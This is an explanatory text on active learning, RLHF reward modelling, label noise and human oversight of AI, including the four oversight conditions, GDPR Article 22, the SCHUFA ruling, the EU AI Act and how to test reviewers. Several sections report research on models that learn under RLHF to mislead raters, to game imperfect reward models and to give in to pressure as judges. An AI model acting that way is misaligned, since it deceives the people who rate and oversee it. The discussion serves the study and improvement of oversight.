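Respondents to a survey by Romberg and colleagues described 33 recent active learning projects with human labellers. Most used small pretrained models, and only two used models with more than a billion parameters. Uncertainty sampling was still the most common method. Respondents called 91% of the projects successful but said active learning was effective in only 67%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the survey team had personally invited hundreds of researchers who had published on active learning.

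The method can also work for larger models. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google chooses examples for fine-tuning language models to detect unsafe advertisements. The 10,000x figure is Google's own and concerns one task. Pretraining is unlikely to be enough for that task, because the model has to learn exactly what a particular company's policy prohibits.

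### Preference learning and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reply to an angry customer has no single correct wording to use as a label, but people can say which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such comparisons to train a reward model that scores any output, and then train the language model to write outputs that score well.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to comparisons. If outputs A and B have the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

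P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% predicted probability that a person will prefer A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.37 if the person chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B, so a less likely choice changes the model more.

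If the person chooses B, one training step might lower A's score by 0.345 and raise B's by the same amount. The difference shrinks to 0.11, and the predicted preference for A falls to 53%. In practice, the step adjusts the reward model's parameters rather than two stored scores, so the scores of similar replies to other customers can also rise or fall, even if no reviewer has seen those replies.

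The language model's own training then aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × (distance from the original model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this penalty is needed because almost all possible strings of text are meaningless, but the reward model scores every one of them, and some nonsense will score highly by accident. With the penalty, the ideal model gives each output its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, so a small β lets the reward change the model's behaviour a great deal.

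Even sensible text can score higher than it should because of the reward model's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, cites research by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which too much training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the system's score from a better reward model. The book advises developers to test the finished system on fresh human judgements rather than rely on a high reward alone.

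### When models supply the feedback

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers also have models compare outputs, usually following instructions that people wrote. Mitchell and colleagues describe a shift towards this practice, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for economic reasons. When a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on a program, developers can use that check as the reward.

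People still have to decide what the instructions should ask for and what the tests should cover. Developers also check a model judge against human judgements, and people can decide the cases where the model's judgement is uncertain. If the company used a model to compare replies, for example, somebody would still have to decide whether a polite refusal is better than a generous exception.

A model judge's preferences can be unstable too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 language models choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu openly pressed models to change their minds, they typically gave in about 91% of the time. This is a reason not to let the model under training argue with its judge, though a judge that only compares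 two answers once would not face this pressure.

### How reviewers' mistakes enter the training data

The company could treat every approval as a sign that an answer was good. In the earlier example with obvious and subtle errors, its records would look like this:

| Answers | Number | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9,500 | 9,310 | 98% |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 60 | 60% |
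| Obvious errors | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Training on these records still favours sound answers. But when the machine can't find the right answer, reviewers approve subtle errors six times as often as obvious ones, so the machine can improve its score by making its errors harder to see. If approval fatigue leads reviewers to accept everything unread, all three kinds of answer will have a 100% approval rate in the records.

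Training can also magnify a mild preference. Suppose the machine lacks the answer to some questions, and responds to them with "I don't know" 95% of the time and a confident guess the other 5%. Reviewers who don't check the facts prefer the guess in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Ideal training then raises the share of guesses from 5% to about 13% if β is 1, or to 74% if β is 0.25.

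*Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that people may also give a correct answer a low rating because they don't understand it, which makes a model trained on those ratings less likely to give answers that go beyond what its raters know.

Random mistakes do a different kind of damage by shrinking the learned differences in reward. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time, the difference in reward is 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, A wins only 74% of comparisons and the difference falls to about 1.05. A still ranks above B, so a test that only counts correct rankings would not reveal the problem.

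Wu trained two small reward models on a public set of human comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's ranking accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in reward fell by half when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. Yet the score it gave the chosen answer kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the results were steadily improving.

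### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that models could learn to persuade people without becoming more accurate. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people with limited time to judge the outputs. The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. People also approved more of the wrong outputs.

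Later work has cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

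Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with a newer model, the full stories and some other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had also cut some problems short.

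*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply in which the original researchers defended their design. They argued that many developers have to shorten texts and that real raters can't check a long document for every answer. This is a fair description of some review work, but the 2024 paper had presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning the cuts. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when a judge lacks the facts than of what RLHF usually does. The company's reviewers would lack the facts in the same way if they rated answers about customers' accounts without seeing the accounts.

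Other evidence supports the general concern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%. In a test based on a marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and statements that are true but misleading. The study measured the language of the answers, not how many people they deceived. Chandna and colleagues share the concern and add that training on ordinary users' reactions, as distinct from paid raters' judgements, has led deployed systems to mislead people.

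### Safeguards for the training data

**Expert relabelling.** A random audit of the company's approvals shows roughly how many are wrong. To repair the data, experts should start with the closest comparisons. In Wu's experiments, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed the smaller model's preference in 40% of pairs, while reversing them on the clearest 30% changed it in 23%.

Direct inspection can also reveal faults that raters did not cause. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but people found the bug only months after the dataset's release.

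**Measured agreement.** Two raters who judge the same cases will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two reviewers who each approve 94% of answers at random would agree 89% of the time, with a kappa of zero. When raters compare two outputs, chance agreement is about 50%. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in 56% of cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.12. Careful raters may still disagree because they want different things from an answer. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because raters can share a mistake.

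Asking raters to give reasons may not help much. Wu had 50 people choose between two answers and then explain their choice, but on some trials the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. This suggests that a sensible written reason is weak evidence of a firm preference, though it doesn't show how many labels are wrong in real labelling work, where nobody swaps the answers.

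**Leaving out routine approvals.** The company could exclude approvals that reviewers gave in a second or two and keep those that experts have checked. It should not train only on rejections, because 190 of the 590 answers its reviewers reject are sound. Answers that reviewers wrote before seeing the machine's version are also useful, because the machine could not have influenced them.

The evidence for these measures is uneven. Wu showed that a statistical test comparing a reward model with one trained on clean labels could detect when 20% of the labels were reversed, which supports keeping a set of labels that experts have checked. The experiment did not test whether relabelling produces a better language model. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should train on approvals only if they also check the approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing, but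 they have not tested this. They also propose tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as its reviewers tire. This could be an early warning, though output may also become easier to skim because the writing has improved.

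## Who oversees, with what power, and how oversight is tested

A reviewer who notices every error still can't protect customers if the software sends the answers they reject. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of a system they oversee.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

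Suppose the company has sold an electric heater that the manufacturer has since recalled because it can catch fire. A customer asks whether the heater is safe to use, and the machine writes that it is. The lack of any one condition is enough to let this answer through:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the answer gets through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that changes the outcome | The reviewer rejects the answer, but the software has already sent it |
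| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what to do about it | The recall notice is in a database that the reviewer can't open |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | After six hours without a break, the reviewer no longer takes in what they read |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | The reviewer knows about the recall, but earns a bonus for each approval and lets the answer go |

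An unattractive option still gives a reviewer causal power, but one that doesn't work, such as a broken stop button, does not. A reviewer who can halt the machine has this power even though halting it would hold up thousands of other answers.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is then someone who is morally responsible and also wants to reduce the risk. Several people can share this responsibility, and the law may assign responsibility differently.

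A measure that supports one condition may weaken another. If reviewers must explain every rejection in a report, they may read more carefully but may also approve a doubtful answer to avoid the paperwork. A second role can create a similar conflict. A hiring manager who must also check a selection program for unfairness may hesitate to invite candidates whom the program ranked lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, though no design can prevent ill will.

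Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but do not say how much is enough, so almost any missed error can look afterwards like the result of a lack of knowledge or self-control. Their conditions help explain why review fails, but an organisation needs tests to find out how often it fails.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

One person rarely has all the necessary power and knowledge. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, which means that an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. They divide it into at least three layers, which the company could organise like this:

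| Layer | Purpose | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Stop or correct single outputs before they do harm | Reviewers read answers and reject wrong ones |
| Systemic | Find patterns across many outputs and change the system | Analysts audit a random sample each week and can retrain the machine |
| Compliance | Enforce laws and contracts | A compliance officer checks refund answers against consumer law and can order changes |

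The layers can catch different problems. The reviewers' figures did not reveal the 300 extra errors that appeared among the 9,000 unread answers after the returns policy changed. But if the analysts audited a random 400 of them, they would find about 22 errors instead of 9, and could correct the machine itself. A reviewer who saw one of these errors could also warn the analysts, if the company provided a way to do so.

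Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims of oversight, in increasing order of difficulty:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. At the company, staff would answer customers themselves during a breakdown.
- **Error detection.** A person finds wrong outputs and overrides them.
- **Synergy.** A person overrides wrong outputs but leaves right ones alone, so that the two together do better than either alone.

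The reviewer who catches 80% of errors and spoils 2% of correct answers detects errors regardless of the machine's accuracy. But by the condition for useful review, they can achieve synergy only while the machine is less than about 97.6% accurate. If the company needs only handover, it should pay for people who can write answers at short notice rather than people who read 10,000 drafts a week.

A reviewer with the authority to intervene may still lack a practical way to do so. If staff can stop the wrong answers about the heater only by switching off the whole system, they may wait too long. The company could instead let them block all answers about one product.

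Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These trials suggest the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but did not test whether it reduces harm.

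### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

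Even then, the organisation must protect the person's rights. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, says this may include a right to human intervention. Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole, because an organisation could have a person take the last step and follow the machine every time. The SCHUFA case concerned a similar arrangement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments, and lenders use its scores. It argued that scoring alone was not a decision, because the lender made any harmful decision.

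The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Calculating a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract, the National Law Review reports. This was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The ruling did not settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed it.

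Having a lender's employee at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The test has no numerical threshold, so records of how often employees depart from the score could be important evidence. Most of the company's answers, such as those about opening hours, would probably fall outside the article because they decide nothing significant about anyone, but an automated refusal of credit probably would not.

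### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. Ordinary customer service is not among them, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the company's answering machine, but it would apply to a program the company used to sort job applications.

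Providers, which develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also identify suitable oversight measures for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do five things, which Sterz and colleagues relate to their own conditions:

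| What overseers must be able to do | Condition it supports |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Override, reverse or disregard an output, or not use the system | Causal power and self-control |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Causal power and self-control |

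Article 26(2) adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act barely addresses overseers' intentions because it regulates conduct. Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list for leaving out the system's input. If a program rejects an applicant because it misread a date on their CV, an overseer who sees only the score can't detect the mistake.

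The Act doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. Technical standards may make the duties more precise, but courts will still have to decide whether oversight was effective in a particular case.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

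| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

These rules were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. Lawmakers postponed the duties because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. However, the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

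The Act covers a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. An employer could therefore install a recruitment program in November 2027 and keep using it without coming under Article 14, as long as its design did not change significantly.

### Do oversight rules make flawed systems look safe?

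In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents. He objected that such policies rely on people for oversight they often can't provide. Requiring it may therefore create an illusion of control and help to legitimise a flawed system. Critics also find it ironic that organisations often adopt AI to outperform human experts and then ask those experts to correct it.

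Bad review can do more harm than none if it makes customers less careful. Suppose customers question 30% of wrong answers when they know that nobody checks them. Without review, 350 of the 500 weekly errors would mislead someone. If the company promises that a person has checked every answer, suppose customers question only 10% of the wrong ones. If its reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, 450 reach customers and 405 mislead someone.

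Sterz and colleagues reply that people have caught machine errors in some settings, and that better designs can help. In one such design, the machine produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the list has only one entry, the machine decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from it. People who chose from such lists were more accurate on some tasks.

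These successes show that oversight can work, but they do not show that a law requiring oversight will make it effective. Green instead proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. This proposal fits well with the four conditions, which can guide the design of the overseer's job before anyone measures the results. The SCHUFA ruling also addresses part of the objection, because the court considered how strongly a lender relies on the score and not just whether the lender takes the final step.

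To test Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, researchers would have to find out, besides measuring reviewers, whether governments would still use those systems if they couldn't cite a human overseer.

### Blame without control

M. C. Elish warned in *Moral crumple zones* (2019) that overseers may take the blame for failures they could not prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, an overseer can absorb the blame and protect the designers and managers.

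The company's reviewers would be in this position if the machine wrote 30,000 answers a week and they had one minute to check each answer instead of three. They would miss 900 errors, 600 of them because of the company's time limit, but the company's records would list a reviewer's name beside all 900.

According to Sterz and colleagues, people who lack the necessary power, knowledge or self-control are not morally responsible, so blaming them is a mistake. A manager who knew about the problem and could have fixed it may be responsible instead. This is a good account of who deserves blame, but it doesn't stop an employer from blaming the wrong person. A company would protect reviewers better by recording how much time they had, what information they could see and what happened to the answers they rejected.

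People without control may also feel less responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Elish's warning, by contrast, is about how other people judge overseers.

### When checking means redoing the work

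In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review defeats the purpose of many uses of general-purpose AI. A narrow tool, such as a facial recognition program, gives a limited output with a known error rate, and an officer adds information that the tool lacks. A language model can write the whole analysis. To find an error in it, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or do the work the model was supposed to save.

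The argument is strongest for omissions. Suppose a model summarizes 200 pages of witness statements in 30 claims, each with a page reference. A detective can check the claims in half an hour, at a minute each. But to find out whether the summary omits anything important, the detective has to read all 200 pages, which takes five hours at 40 pages an hour.

Reviewers can check a summary faster when they already know the material, as reporters at Bergens Tidende do when checking AI summaries of their own stories. An officer who took witness statements could probably check a summary of them quickly too, but a supervisor who had not read them could not.

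Recchia and colleagues' experiment gives some support to Relins and Birks, because people who checked GPT-4's answers did no better than people who researched the questions without AI help. However, the comparison group was very small, and the questions were chosen to be difficult.

Police could also read a random sample of files in full to estimate how often summaries omit something important. This would preserve most of the time saved but would not protect people whose files were outside the sample. How much that matters depends on what officers do with the summaries. Relins and Birks point out that an incident summary may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone needs protection. The question about the heater would also look routine in the company's queue.

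Relins and Birks recommend that police use narrow tools where they can do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence about how it behaves in specific police tasks. Detectives could gather some of this evidence by comparing AI summaries of closed cases with the full files, without relying on the summaries. The comparison could also show how much work review takes, since Relins and Birks base their conclusion on reasoning about the technology and did not time reviewers.

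### How to test reviewers

The company can test handover by switching the machine off for an hour without warning and seeing whether staff keep up. It can measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting some. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it and records the result.

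If the company plants 100 errors in a week and reviewers catch 80, the group's catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Each reviewer sees only about eight planted errors a week, so measuring one person this precisely takes about three months. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software has to withdraw it before it reaches a customer.

Planted errors must resemble real ones. If the company planted only obvious errors, it would overestimate how many real ones its reviewers catch. Planting errors can also change the share of errors reviewers catch, which is what the test is meant to measure. If the machine made only 50 real errors a week, 100 planted ones would triple the total and might make reviewers more alert than usual.

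To measure what reviewers add, the company can compare the results with and without them. It could keep the machine's drafts of 400 random answers and have experts judge both the drafts and the reviewers' decisions. If review works as the company assumes, the experts will find about 20 wrong drafts and see that reviewers approved about four of them. They will also find that reviewers rejected about eight sound drafts, a mistake that planted errors can't reveal. No customer has to go without review for this test. To test for synergy, the company would also need some staff to answer the same questions without the machine.

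Override records show how often reviewers reject or change the machine's output. They are easy to collect but reveal only obvious failures. A full-time reviewer reads about 800 of the company's answers a week and should reject about 47. A reviewer who rejects none is probably not reading them, but a reviewer could also reject 47 and choose the wrong ones. The company should also record whether the software held back each rejected answer, since that tests the reviewer's causal power.

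In an independent re-review, a second person judges the same cases without seeing the first person's verdicts. If the reviewers find *a* and *b* real errors and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose 2,000 answers contain 100 errors, and two reviewers each find 80. If they work independently and all the errors are equally hard to spot, they will both find about 64 of the same errors. The formula then gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, even though nobody has found every error.

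If there are 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and each of two reviewers catches 90% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, both will catch about 68 of the same errors. The formula then estimates a total of only 94. Together the reviewers have found 92, so the company would think two errors remained when there were really eight. Re-review therefore underestimates the number of errors that everyone finds hard to catch, and a more careful check of a small sample can show by how much.

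### How often organisations test oversight

Airport security screeners are unusual in that they are tested regularly during their normal work. In breast-cancer screening, double reading routinely adds a second judgement, but its purpose is to find cancers, not to test radiologists. For most other kinds of review, little published evidence shows how often employers test their reviewers.

Even researchers often leave out a necessary comparison. Most of the experiments in AutoAnalysis, for example, didn't measure the AI alone. Studies of code review have mostly counted approvals, comments and reverts, which don't show what share of the faults reviewers caught.

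Gaube and colleagues say that testing whether oversight meets legal requirements is difficult because the criteria are hard to turn into measurements. A hospital could measure what share of planted errors its radiologists catch, for example, but Article 14 sets no minimum rate.
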